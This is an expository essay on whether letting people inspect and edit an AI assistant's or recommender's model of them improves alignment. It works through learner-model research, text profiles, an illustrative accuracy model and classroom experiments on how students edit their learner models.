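# Does letting people inspect and edit an AI assistant's model of them improve alignment?

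## What a user model is, and what it would mean for editing to improve alignment

A user model is the information that a computer system holds about a person and uses to adapt its behaviour to them. Streaming services use one to choose films, tutoring programs to choose the next exercise, advertising platforms to choose adverts, and AI assistants to pitch an answer at the right level. The idea goes back to the late 1970s. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) describes an early success from 1979, a program called Grundy that recommended novels. Grundy assigned readers to stereotypes, which were ready-made sets of traits, and picked books to match.

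Most user models are hidden from users, but some systems let people see and change part of what the system holds about them, in the hope that their corrections will make it serve them better. The profile is the part that a system can show as readable entries or text. The distinction between model and profile matters for editing because a system can hold and use a good deal of information that its profile leaves out. Purificato and colleagues collected thirteen published definitions of "user model" and "user profile" and concluded that the two terms are synonyms, and treating them that way does no harm for most other purposes.

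### One person in three forms

Ines, an invented user, reads crime novels and is learning Italian. For three weeks in spring, she asked many questions about low-sugar cooking because her father had just learned that he had type 2 diabetes. She uses a single service that recommends reading and recipes and answers questions. She never filled in a form about herself. Purificato and colleagues call form-filling explicit profiling and inference from behaviour implicit profiling. They describe a long shift towards implicit profiling, as people found forms tedious or did not want to disclose the answers.

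The simplest model the service could build from her behaviour is a list of weighted keywords: diabetes 0.9, crime fiction 0.7, Italian 0.4. Each weight rises when the word turns up in what she reads or asks. To score an article, the service adds up the weights of the keywords in it, so a piece on diabetes in an Italian newspaper gets 1.3 and a review of a thriller gets 0.7. Ines can read this list and delete "diabetes", but she can't record that it is her father who has diabetes. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that long lists accumulate keywords at different levels of detail, and that changing the recommendations can take a lot of work.

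Many recommenders instead represent each user as a vector, which is a row of numbers. Each item has a vector too, and the service learns all the vectors together from the behaviour of many users. In a common version, it predicts how much Ines will like an item by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Real vectors are longer, but if Ines's were just (0.8, −0.3), a low-sugar cookbook at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69. A football annual at (−0.2, 0.7) would score −0.16 − 0.21 = −0.37, so the service would recommend the cookbook. The service has a user model of Ines but no profile worth showing her, because neither of her numbers means "diabetes", and lowering her 0.8 to 0.2 would change the scores of nearly all the items in the catalogue at once.

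The newest form is a text profile, written in ordinary sentences, that a language model reads before it answers or recommends. Ines's might read: "Ines has type 2 diabetes and wants low-sugar recipes. She enjoys crime novels. She is learning Italian and prefers full translations." *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) names two basic edits to a profile like this, removing a wrong inference and adding a preference. Ines makes both when she deletes the claim that she has diabetes and writes that she cooks for her diabetic father on Sundays.

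Radlinski and colleagues proposed that recommenders should work from text of this kind. One component would write a summary of limited length from a person's ratings or behaviour, and another would rank items using only that summary. In their made-up example, a summary based on a viewer's ratings of nine films mentions a taste for prison films and a dislike of romantic comedies, and the recommendations include *Felon*. The viewer then removes the mention of prison films and explains that refined romantic comedies are fine but drunken antics are not, and *Roman Holiday* appears in the recommendations. The rewritten summary also includes a preference that applies mainly at the end of the week, which would be awkward to express as a keyword.

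The limit on length matters because the proposal depends on people being able to check the summary. A longer summary can capture more about a person, but it also takes longer to check. A system is scrutable if a person can find out what it holds about them, why, and how to change it. A forty-page profile would fail this test in practice, even if it were clearly written.

### Looking, changing and arguing

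People can have different degrees of access to a user model. They can only view an inspectable profile, but they can change an editable one freely and a negotiated one by arguing or giving evidence. Education researchers have drawn finer distinctions because they have long worked with learner models (a tutoring system's estimates of what a student knows and misunderstands) and open learner models, which the student can see. Bull's lecture slides, *Open Learner Models*, list seven degrees of access, from most system control to most student control, with a doubt about each.

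| Degree of access | How it works | Bull's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | The student looks at the model | Is it frustrating not to be able to change it? |
| System-encouraged | The program leads the student to see a difficulty, and the student can then change the model | Will students bother? |
| Co-operative | The program asks for facts that it cannot infer | Will students want to supply them? |
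| Persuasion | The student requests a test; the system decides | Is it frustrating if the model stays the same? |
| Negotiated | Student and system share control and discuss the entry | Will students bother? |
| Added evidence | The student adds evidence for the system to consider | Is it frustrating if little changes? |
| Editable | The student changes entries directly | Can students do so accurately? |

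Persuasion and added evidence both fit under negotiation in a broad sense, since the student has to supply some reason for the change.

Bull's slides include a sample negotiation from Mr Collins, a program that taught Portuguese pronoun placement. The program kept two ratings for each grammar rule, the student's own confidence and the system's confidence in the student. In the sample, the system's rating for one rule is "unsure", and the student tries to raise it to "very sure". The program responds that this is too high and lists the student's last five sentences, two of which were correct. The student can then choose from a menu to accept the decision, accept a compromise, ask for a justification, look at the model again, or give a justification.

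Ines would find it absurd to have to negotiate over whether she has diabetes, because she knows and the service doesn't. Negotiation is more reasonable if she wants to change "beginner in Italian" to "advanced", because the service has a record of her mistakes and she may be overestimating her ability. In *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*, Tanimoto (2005) adds that negotiation lets students record an objection even when the system refuses to change the model, which may make them less tempted to tamper with it.

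### Three tests of alignment

AI alignment usually means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. For user models, the relevant sense is narrower and concerns one system and one person. Here "aligned" can mean that the profile is accurate, that the assistant's behaviour serves the person's considered wishes and interests, or that the person's trust is calibrated. These need separate tests, because editing a profile could improve one and leave the others unchanged.

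The accuracy of a profile is usually simple to judge. Ines does not have diabetes, so the line in her profile saying she does is false. Accuracy is harder to judge for tastes and habits, because a profile can describe either what someone has done or what they want from now on. Radlinski and colleagues consider it an advantage of text profiles that people can state the difference.

Serving the person can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI agent might align with. Suppose Ines pastes in a message from an Italian neighbour and types "translate". An assistant that follows her instructions gives her a translation, perhaps a stiffly literal one. One that follows her intentions gives her something readable. One that follows her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests she prefers, will start translating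 everything unasked, because she has always asked before. One that follows her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she were rational and had the facts, might offer a few hints first, since she is trying to learn the language. One that follows her interests does whatever is in fact good for her. The sixth is values, meaning what the agent morally ought to do, which also depends on other people. Stealing, for example, might be in someone's interest without their being entitled to steal.

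"Considered wishes and interests" covers both informed preferences and interests, which can conflict. Ines might decide, fully informed and clear-headed, to keep reading thrillers until two in the morning, and no formula settles what an assistant should do then. But her informed preferences and her interests are both better targets than her clicks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences inferred from behaviour may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, as when people who have had little learn to want little. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise training methods for relying on ratings of single replies, and so treating momentary satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit.

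A researcher can still test for the difference fairly concretely. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) sets a user's long-term goal against a conflicting immediate preference, then compares each later reply with the assistant's first one. The assistant counts as giving in to the preference if, for instance, it plays down what the goal requires or stops pressing for steps that are necessary but hard. For Ines, the goal is to speak Italian and the preference is to have the translation now.

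*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines what it takes for a user to align an algorithm with her interests when her actions do not reflect them. Without an editable profile, Ines would have to steer the service through her behaviour, refusing translations she wants until it stopped offering them. With one, she can write a single sentence instead. I think this is most of the idea's appeal to its supporters.

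Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system really is. The idea comes from research on industrial automation. Lee and See observe in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when a complete understanding of it is impractical, as it is for almost everyone using an AI assistant. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains that trust leads to misuse when it exceeds the system's trustworthiness and to disuse when it falls short. The aim is therefore not simply to increase trust. If Ines finds four errors in her profile and starts double-checking the service's advice about her father's diet, her trust has fallen but may well be better calibrated.

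Researchers usually test this by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this method suits only well-defined problems, where someone can say which outputs are correct and that standard stays fixed. An AI system, however, may change the preferences its user judges it by. Some questions in a profile are well defined, such as whether Ines has diabetes. How much she should want to struggle with Italian has no correct answer in the same sense, and a year with an obliging assistant might change what she would say.

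The tests can conflict. If Ines keeps the line about full translations, the profile describes her habits accurately and the assistant follows it, but her Italian doesn't improve. Replacing it with a line saying she prefers to work messages out for herself would misdescribe her behaviour but may serve her better. An accurate profile can also lead to sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. For example, a correct note that she is easily discouraged could lead the assistant to praise her bad grammar.

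A user's trust may not match the accuracy of the profile or the quality of the service. Suppose Ines corrects the line about diabetes, sees the new sentence on the screen, and feels that the service now understands her situation. If the software doesn't use that sentence when it picks recipes, the profile is more accurate but the service is no better, and she relies on it more than she should. Alternatively, the correction might improve the recipes, but the errors she saw might discourage her from asking about anything else, including Italian grammar, which the assistant is excellent at.

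### Five steps between an edit and a benefit

For editing to help someone, five things have to happen in order:

1. The person opens the profile.
2. They notice an error.
3. They change it in the right direction.
4. The system acts on the change.
5. The result is better for them.

The whole chain is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step had an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, but they show why good results on a single step are weak evidence that the whole chain will succeed.

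Ines will open the profile only if she knows it exists and thinks it is worth visiting. Radlinski and colleagues argue that people will make the effort only if it is small and the improvement shows quickly. Whether she then notices an error depends on the kind of error. She will spot the diabetes error immediately, but she may miss a mistaken estimate of her grammar, because people still learning a subject are poorly placed to judge a diagnosis of what they misunderstand. Tanimoto accordingly separates how much of a model a system shows from how much it helps people interpret it. Without that help, Ines could see the whole model and still not understand it.

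An edit can accidentally change the assistant's behavior for the worse. If she deletes the sentence about diabetes, she also loses the low-sugar recipes she wanted for Sundays. Other bad edits are less innocent. Tanimoto worries that students will remove unflattering entries instead of learning the material. A bad edit is worse than never opening the page, because a system that reliably follows edits will also follow harmful ones.

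Whether the system acts on the change depends on the software, and the person often cannot tell. The edit effect measures how far the output changes in the intended direction when someone edits the profile. A text profile may be only one of several inputs. The assistant may also draw on the current conversation or on its memory, the information about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. The neural network may also have a hidden user model, which represents things about Ines in the network's internal activity whether or not any text mentions them. Her edit may not change that hidden model.

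Recipes that match the corrected profile are a good sign, but whether Ines and her father are better off matters more, and that may take months to show. *Position* (2026), an argument for language models that serve well-being, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals, not what the user endorses at the end of a turn. Some benefits could also come from inspection without any edit. A student who sees a learner model may think harder about what to study, and a person who reads their profile may learn how far to trust it.

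No single kind of study covers all five steps equally well. Usage logs from deployed products can show how many people open a profile and change something, but seldom whether the change was right. To study noticing and correcting, researchers can plant an error whose right answer they know in a profile and watch what people do, but if they have sat everyone down in front of the profile, the experiment can't show who would have opened it at home. Tests on models without people can measure the edit effect over thousands of edits at little expense, and can compare the new output with stored ratings, which are a weak proxy for benefit. Classroom experiments have an advantage at the last step because an exam score does not depend on how the student felt about the software. Interviews and short user studies can show what people meant by an edit and whether they liked what followed. A long randomised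 trial, with editing switched on for some users and off for others, would test all five steps at once, but if it found no benefit, researchers would need the other methods to learn which step had failed.

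## The theoretical arguments for and against letting people edit

Researchers argued for opening up user models long before they had much evidence that it helped anyone. The argument started in education. Tutoring programs in the 1980s were designed to infer what students knew from their answers, but John Self, a researcher on AI in education, thought no program could do this completely and correctly. In a 1988 paper, *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling*, he argued that a model only has to be useful, and that a program should avoid guessing and shouldn't diagnose mistakes it can't treat. Showing students the model is one way to avoid guessing, since they can supply what the program would otherwise have to infer. Self also thought students had a right to see the data about themselves, and that seeing it could help them reflect and plan.

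Judy Kay (2001), in *Learner Control*, made this an argument about responsibility. Teachers increasingly wanted students to take charge of their own learning, and Kay found it inconsistent to ask this of them while an incomprehensible system managed that learning. Likewise, if Ines is responsible for judging the service's advice before acting on it, she needs to know that the advice was based on a line describing her as diabetic.

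Kay also gave more practical reasons. Users can catch a system that has inferred too much from too little, as Ines's service did from three weeks of questions about low-sugar cooking. Programmers who know that users will read a model have a reason to be careful about what goes into it. An open model may also prevent what earlier critics called hunting, where a user and a system each keep adjusting to the other. Ines might avoid mentioning sugar for two weeks to stop getting diabetic recipes, and the service might then infer that she has lost interest in cooking.

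*Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes* (Bull and Kay, 2013) lists eleven purposes for opening a learner model to students, including reflection, planning, trust and the right of access. Only two, accuracy and control, clearly require that students can change the model. The paper also mentions that contributing to the model can make students think more precisely about what they know, a benefit that doesn't depend on their edits being right. This benefit is less clear when someone edits an AI assistant's record of their preferences, such as their taste in thrillers.

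Kay also wanted people to see how the system had reached its conclusions. In *Human Computer Interaction*, published by the European computing research consortium ERCIM, she describes accretion, a way of storing user models. An interface built on it can show the sources for each conclusion and how the system interpreted them. Ines might then read "diabetes: inferred from 31 questions in April", which would tell her far more about what had gone wrong than "diabetes" alone.

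Radlinski and colleagues applied the argument to recommender systems. On many services, people can correct the system only by changing their old ratings, which usually has no immediate effect, and a passing interest can keep shaping recommendations long after it ends. One sentence about what a person likes might replace many ratings, and Radlinski and colleagues propose measuring how many. They also expect people to say more about what they like if they see that editing improves their recommendations.

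In 2022 it was unclear whether a recommender could work from text alone without performing much worse. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies since then have found text-profile recommenders about as accurate as existing ones, and sometimes more accurate, but that they are still mainly meant to let users understand and correct their profiles. The case for text profiles therefore depends heavily on whether people make good edits.

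### Clicks and considered preferences

An edit might also give a system information that no amount of recorded behaviour could. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party who sees that a guest has nearly finished a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the bowl, and a well-meaning refill could make things worse.

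Their mathematical model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and in the model, its preferences stand for what the person actually wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as videos, each of which takes time they could spend elsewhere. After each item, there is some chance that system 2 will get nothing from the rest. The item also has some chance of appealing to system 1, in which case the user carries on to the next one without stopping to think.

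Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines's system 2 wants ten videos on average, and that each is worth 1.5 units to her and takes time worth 1 unit. Without system 1, she watches ten and gains 10 × 0.5 = 5 units. Now suppose that after each video, system 1 has a chance *p* of making her watch another. Once she has had enough, she watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, which take just as much time but give her nothing. With *p* = 0.5 that is one extra video, and her gain falls to 4. With *p* = 0.8 it is four extra videos, and her gain falls to 1. Once *p* passes 5/6, she loses more from a visit than she gains. System 2 also decides whether she visits at all, so she then stops visiting.

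Her viewing rises from ten videos towards fifteen until she quits, so a platform that treats viewing time as a sign of satisfaction would conclude that it was serving her increasingly well. The platform in this model sells no advertising and aims only to make her happy, but it fails because it infers what she wants from what she does. If she could write "about ten videos is enough for me", the platform would have the information it was missing.

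Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about online platforms and their feeds, but their argument also supports text profiles, in which people can state aspirations as well as habits. Ines would edit her profile when no new video was about to start, so her edits should be more likely to come from system 2.

However, the preferences people state may not match what they choose, as Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge. Ines may reject an accurate summary of her behaviour, or approve one that doesn't predict what she reads. Suppose she writes that she wants serious Italian novels but keeps reading thrillers. She may really want to change and be failing, in which case the service should follow the profile. Or she may just like the idea of being someone who reads serious Italian novels. Her clicks and profile would look the same in both cases.

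Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the long-run self's preferences are the real ones, but they warn against treating every appeal to impulse as harmful, since people can also have an impulse to eat something healthy, such as salad. To tell the two explanations apart, a service would need further evidence, such as whether Ines was glad afterwards that she had finished the novel.

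### How edits go wrong

Even a sincere edit can be mistaken. Kay accepts that people may rate their own knowledge too high or too low. They can't assess some entries at all. Her example is a mathematics student who finds "minuend" in their learner model. A student who doesn't know that a minuend is the number another is subtracted from can't say whether the entry is right.

When people describe their tastes, the problem is more often that they lack the words. Radlinski and colleagues observe that film critics can describe a preference exactly, while other people may struggle to say more than "I like sci-fi". They suggest letting users pick from ready-made phrases, which is easier than writing but limits users to phrases someone else has thought of.

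People may also edit the model to look better. Tanimoto compares this to students breaking into school computers to change their grades, and expects the temptation to grow as a learner model becomes more like a record of success or failure. Nobody grades Ines on her Italian, so she has less reason to cheat, though she may still prefer to be listed as "advanced".

Letting people inspect the model can cause problems even if nobody edits it. Tanimoto gives the example of a method of grading essays that compares word counts and ignores word order. A student who learned this could hand in gibberish containing the right words. He also worries that designers may leave out whatever is hard to explain, until the model contains little more than test scores.

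Designers can avoid that last problem by keeping a complex model and displaying a simple summary of it. Bull and Kay give the example of SQL-Tutor, a program that teaches a database language. It uses hundreds of constraints to check students' work but shows them their progress on just six topics. This is sensible for students who only want to look at the model, but it would work less well for editing. If a student raised their score on one topic, it wouldn't be obvious which constraints the program should change.

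Kay handles inaccurate edits by keeping what users volunteer separate from what the system observes. A language tutor could then choose Ines's exercises based on her mistakes, whatever she had written about her level, while a book recommender could rely on what she says. This protects the system from bad edits, but she can also change an entry and see no effect, so her access is closer to negotiated than to editable. Bull and Kay leave open who should decide how much each source counts. Students who used one tool that showed them the evidence behind their learner models disagreed about which sources to value.

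Another argument against letting people edit is that it takes work. Kay concedes that control puts an extra load on learners, may distract them from learning, and may be something they don't want. She points to the size of the preference files in Microsoft Word. But she expects people to use their control only occasionally, perhaps when looking back at the end of a learning activity, and argues that it should be there when they want it. This is a good answer to the objection that control is a burden. It gives less support to the claim that editing keeps profiles accurate, because if a profile changes every week and its owner checks it once a year, nobody will have reviewed most of its entries.

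People also have trouble predicting what an edit will do. Radlinski and colleagues note that "Star Wars" could mean a film, a series or a whole fictional universe, and that subjective words mean different things to different people. A slight change in wording might also change the recommendations more than it should. They also cite early information-filtering systems, which matched incoming documents to a user's profile. Letting people edit their profiles didn't really improve the results. They suspect this was because the profiles were made of keywords, and think the idea is worth trying again with modern language models.

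Missing entries are harder to spot than false ones. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes a recommender that uses profiles generated from people's reviews. The average rating in its data was 4 out of 5, and the vast majority of the profiles contained only positive preferences. Ines could agree with every line of such a profile and never notice that it left out the books she can't stand.

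Kay suggests letting people experiment. A student could tell the system that they know far more than they do, watch how the teaching changes, and then undo the edit. Researchers at the University of Sydney tried out a scrutable teaching program called Tutor3. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that participants could generally understand how the program adapted the material and how to control this, although serious challenges remained. Experimenting should work well for recipes, where Ines would see the difference at once, but it would help less with her Italian, where an edit might take months to have a visible effect.

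### When editing makes a profile more accurate

A small model can combine the good and bad effects of editing. It is an illustration and not an estimate, and all the numbers in it are invented. Take a profile in which every entry is either right or wrong, and let

- *a* be the share of entries that are right;
- *q* be the share of entries that the person reviews;
- *d* be the chance that they fix a wrong entry when they review it;
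- *f* be the chance that they spoil a right entry when they review it.

As a share of the whole profile, the person fixes *q*(1 − *a*)*d* and spoils *qaf*. Accuracy after editing is therefore

*a* + *q*[(1 − *a*)*d* − *af*].

Editing helps only if the part in square brackets is positive, which means that *f*/*d* has to be below (1 − *a*)/*a*.

Suppose Ines reviews everything (*q* = 1), fixes 60% of the wrong entries (*d* = 0.6) and spoils 10% of the right ones (*f* = 0.1). If 80 of her 100 entries are right, she fixes 12 and spoils 8, and accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84. If 95 are right, she fixes 3 and spoils 9.5 on average, and accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.885. She is equally careful in both cases, but the more accurate profile has fewer errors to fix and more right entries to spoil.

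| Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing, with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1 | Value of *f* above which editing does harm, with *d* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.032 |
| 0.99 | 0.897 | 0.006 |

The break-even accuracy is *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 0.86 for Ines. If she kept reviewing her profile with the same chances each time, its accuracy would settle at this level wherever it started. Editing therefore improves the profile only if its accuracy starts below this level, so a person whose edits improved an early system's profile could make a later, more accurate system's profile worse. In experiments, the researcher Annika Waern also found that editing helped poor profiles and harmed good ones.

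The share of entries reviewed, *q*, doesn't affect the break-even point. If Ines has time to review only a tenth of her entries, an initial accuracy of 0.80 rises to 0.804 and an initial accuracy of 0.95 falls to 0.9435, so reviewing fewer entries reduces both the benefit and the harm.

This assumes that Ines reviews entries at random, and a system could do better by directing her to the doubtful ones. Radlinski and colleagues suggest separating preferences the user has stated or confirmed from those the system has only inferred. Suppose the system marks 8 entries as doubtful in the profile with 95 right entries, and 4 of the 8 are wrong. If Ines reviews only those 8, she fixes 2.4 and spoils 0.4 on average, which raises accuracy to 0.97. Reviewing every entry with the same care would have lowered the profile's accuracy.

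The model leaves out entries that people add, and it treats all errors as equally bad. When Ines fixes 3 entries and spoils 9 or 10, her edits would still do more good than harm if the errors she fixed were, on average, more than about 3.2 times as harmful as the ones she introduced. That is plausible, since she is more likely to notice a false claim that she has diabetes than a slightly wrong description of her taste in crime novels. But one bad edit can outweigh many good ones, for example if she deletes a correct note about a nut allergy.

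This model also measures only accuracy, which is one of the three tests of alignment. If an edit misdescribes Ines's habits but improves her Italian, the model still counts it as making a correct entry wrong. The model also leaves out trust. After an hour of editing her profile, Ines might rely on the service more than before, even if her edits lowered the profile's accuracy from 95% to 88.5%.

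## Classroom experiments: what students do when shown a model of their knowledge

Whether editing improves a profile depends largely on how often people correct errors in it and how often they introduce new ones. Education is a good place to measure both rates because researchers can test students and compare the results with what the students claim to know.

Any learner model probably contains some errors, but nobody can say for certain which entries are wrong. Some researchers therefore add errors deliberately, without telling the students.

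In *Accuracy of a Learner’s Edits, to Their Learner Model* (2010), Britland showed 20 engineering students at the University of Birmingham a model of their knowledge of the programming language C. All of them had passed a first-year course in C. A program asked them multiple-choice questions on six topics and inferred what each student believed from their five most recent answers on a topic. Each entry in the model began "You believe", followed by a statement about C and a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe". Students could change an entry by clicking another point on the scale, and the program never challenged their edits. They could also open a page of information about each topic.

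Every student's model contained two planted errors. The unflattering error showed a misconception on a topic the student had answered correctly, and the flattering error showed a correct belief on a topic where the student's answers had revealed a misconception. Both errors were at the extreme end of the scale, so fully correcting either one meant moving the entry four points.

Fifteen of the 20 students changed the unflattering error in the right direction: eight by the full four points, six by three and one by two. No student changed the flattering error. Britland reports that Bull, Dong and colleagues (2008), in *Can Students Edit their Learner Model Appropriately*, found the same pattern with other programs, some of which used drop-down menus or shorter scales. Three of Britland's students edited nothing. All three had used open learner models before, and they said they had left the model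 alone because it was accurate.

### Why nobody corrected the flattering error

Britland's two errors differed in more than how flattering they were, so the obvious explanation, that people leave flattering errors alone, may not be the right one. If it is right, Ines would delete the claim that she has diabetes but keep a claim that her Italian is advanced, and the service would keep giving her texts she couldn't read.

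For one thing, the program planted the unflattering error as soon as it had enough answers to model the student, but planted the flattering one only after the student had answered questions on all six topics. By then students could click a button and finish, so they had much less opportunity to notice the flattering error.

The errors were also in different parts of the model, and students edited some parts far more than others.

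| Section of the model | Students who edited it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 |

The unflattering error was almost certainly in section 1. Britland places it near the start, and for 17 of the 20 students, the change to the error equals the change to section 1 in points. If the flattering error was in the same section for everyone, it must have been in section 6, because at least eight students edited each of the other sections. The finding that nobody corrected the flattering error may therefore be the same as the finding that nobody edited section 6.

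Tiredness alone doesn't explain this very well. As many students edited section 5 as section 2, so one would expect at least a few to edit section 6. The late planting is a better explanation and could account for the whole result.

A third possibility is that students learned the right answer from the flattering error. Suppose, to invent an example, that a student thinks the first item in a C array is number 1, when it is number 0. The flattering error would read "You believe that the first item in an array is number 0". To correct it, the student would have to remember having answered differently, and then reject a true statement in favour of their own mistake. They are more likely to think "yes, of course, 0" and move on. They then believe it, so the entry is no longer an error. The unflattering error is much easier to correct, because a student who knows that arrays start at 0 only has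 to notice that the statement is false.

Britland also suggests that students may have recognised the statement as correct and seen no reason to change it. The other edits fit this explanation, since 48 of the 51 edits students made moved the entry towards the correct view of C. Students may have treated the model as another quiz and judged whether each statement was true, when they were meant to judge whether they had believed it. But students who wanted to look good would have made the same edits, so these numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

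Britland proposed a crossover experiment to deal with the problem of order. Two groups of students would use the program twice, with the questions and errors in a different order each time. If students still ignored the flattering error when it came early, its timing could not be the cause. To separate vanity from learning, an experiment would need an error that praises the student without giving away the answer, such as "You understand arrays well".

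### How accurate the models were after editing

Students also edited entries that Britland had left alone. If the planted errors were in sections 1 and 6, the other four sections contained 80 unaltered entries across the 20 students, and the students changed 35 of them.

Students fixed 15 of the 40 planted errors, at least partly, so *d* is roughly 0.38. If all 80 unaltered entries were originally right, students made 35 of them wrong, so *f* is roughly 0.44. Editing would then have reduced the accuracy of the models from 67% to 50%. At these rates, editing improves a model only if more than half of its entries are wrong.

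The estimate is probably too harsh. It treats the program's inferences as the truth, but five multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what someone believes, especially since a student who guesses will get about a quarter right. Some edits may also have recorded real learning. Seventeen students opened at least one page of information, and one said they had edited the model after reading it to show their "new understanding". If 10 of the 35 edits were like this, the students would have fixed 25 entries and spoiled 25, and the models' accuracy would not have changed.

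Fifteen students finished with a model that made them look stronger than their answers justified. The average number of topics that the model showed a student understanding correctly rose from 2.15 to 3.85. The planted errors caused some of this increase. A student who corrected only the unflattering error would end up with credit for one topic too many, because the flattering error was still there. One student did this and went from two topics to three.

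Others made much larger edits. One student, whose answers showed knowledge of only one topic, edited the model to show five. Britland concludes that weaker students made bolder edits, which would be worrying because they have the most to lose from lessons that are too hard. But the evidence is weak, because two other students also showed knowledge of only one topic and neither edited anything.

The laboratory setting may have encouraged editing, since the students had a model and an edit button in front of them and nothing depended on the result. Britland and three colleagues report different results from real courses in a position paper about editable models. In one course, 135 students had access to an editable model for two terms and made very few edits. In another, 18 students could edit a model that counted for 5% of their course mark, and only one of them edited it before the deadline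 to claim knowledge that the program had not verified.

This is some evidence against Tanimoto's worry that students would tamper with their records, although there were only 18 students and 5% of a mark is a small incentive. The result is less reassuring about accuracy, because a model that hardly anyone edits keeps its original errors.

### How well students can judge themselves

Students may edit the model badly because they don't know what they know. In *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (2011), Long and Aleven studied 47 high school students near Pittsburgh who had used Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics teaching program, for at least three years. The program shows a bar for each skill. The bar grows as the student answers questions and turns gold when the program rates the skill as mastered. Students can see the bars but can't edit them.

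For 35 of the students, Long and Aleven picked one skill that the program rated high and one that it rated low. The students then rated their own mastery of each skill from 1 to 7, without looking at the bars. Their average rating was 4.97 for the high-rated skills and 5.16 for the low-rated ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About two-thirds of the students wanted more practice, whether they were asked about the high-rated skill or the low-rated one.

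If these students had been able to edit their bars to match their own ratings, the bars would no longer have shown which skills were strong and which were weak. The students may still have had some idea of what they were good at. The survey used the program's short label for each skill, and their teacher found some of the labels confusing. Only about a quarter of the students could give an example of a problem that used the skill. They may have been able to solve such problems without recognising the names, like Kay's student with "minuend".

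Twenty-eight of the 47 students reported looking at the bars after every problem, and one of the five students Long and Aleven interviewed said, "If it goes down, you get mad." But the students seem to have used the bars mainly to see how much work was left. According to their teacher, most students "just want to get it done and move on."

Bull and Kay had suggested that disagreeing with a learner model might prompt students to reflect. In the survey, 30 students said they sometimes disagreed with the bars, and 19 of them (63%) said they reflected on what they had learned at the end of a section. Of the 17 who did not report disagreeing, 13 (76%) said the same. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that disagreement leads to reflection. Long and Aleven suspect that a display like this can even hinder reflection, because students who can see what they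 have mastered don't need to work it out. They suggest asking students to assess themselves before showing them the bars.

In *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model* (2006), Mabbott and Bull let students edit a learner model directly, try to persuade the system to change it, or negotiate over its contents. Many students were less comfortable with direct control than with arrangements that gave the system the final say. Britland adds that some saw the model as an assessment and thought editing it would be cheating, while others wanted the option to edit.

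Students can have good reasons to edit the program's estimate of their knowledge. They may already know a topic when they start using the program, may have understood something in a lecture the day before, or may have guessed several answers correctly and want to lower their rating. In each case the student has information that the program lacks. The difficulty is letting them add it without also letting them overwrite good evidence with a bad guess about what they know.

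### Arguing with the model

In negotiation, students have to back up the changes they want made to their models. *Did I Say What I Think I Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) reports a preliminary evaluation of Mr Collins, a program for teaching Portuguese pronouns, in which students were willing to inspect their models and challenged them when they disagreed.

The program itself started a discussion if its rating for a grammar rule and the student's own were more than one point apart on a four-point scale. This matters because a student who overestimates their ability is unlikely to start one.

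Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, compared letting children inspect a model of their knowledge with also letting them negotiate it. They divided 25 children aged 10 and 11 into two groups of similar ability. Both groups used a program called CALMsystem to answer questions on six science topics, and both could see the program's rating of their knowledge next to their own. One group could also discuss the ratings with a chatbot. The children used the program for two hours in total, over two sessions three weeks apart.

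The program stored each rating as a number between 0 and 1 and showed it to the children as "low", "moderate", "good" or "high", with a smiley face. It updated its own rating after each answer with the formula

new rating = (1 − *α*) × old rating + *α* × result,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* determines how much the latest answer counts. With an invented *α* of 0.3, a child with a rating of 0.20 would go up to 0.44 after one right answer and 0.61 after two. That is enough to move from "low" to "good".

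Kerly and Bull added up the differences between the child's rating and the program's rating on six topics. The total averaged 1.74 at the start and 0.82 at the end.

| Average per child | Inspection only | Inspection and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the total difference between ratings | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Fall in the number of topics with different levels | 1.5 | 3.15 |
| Questions answered | 51 | 35 |

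The gap between ratings shrank three times as much in the group with the chatbot, and this difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that inspection works on its own is weaker. The fall of 0.45 with inspection alone is statistically significant only if one assumes in advance that inspection can't widen the gap, and it did for at least one child. In the chatbot group, the gap narrowed for every child.

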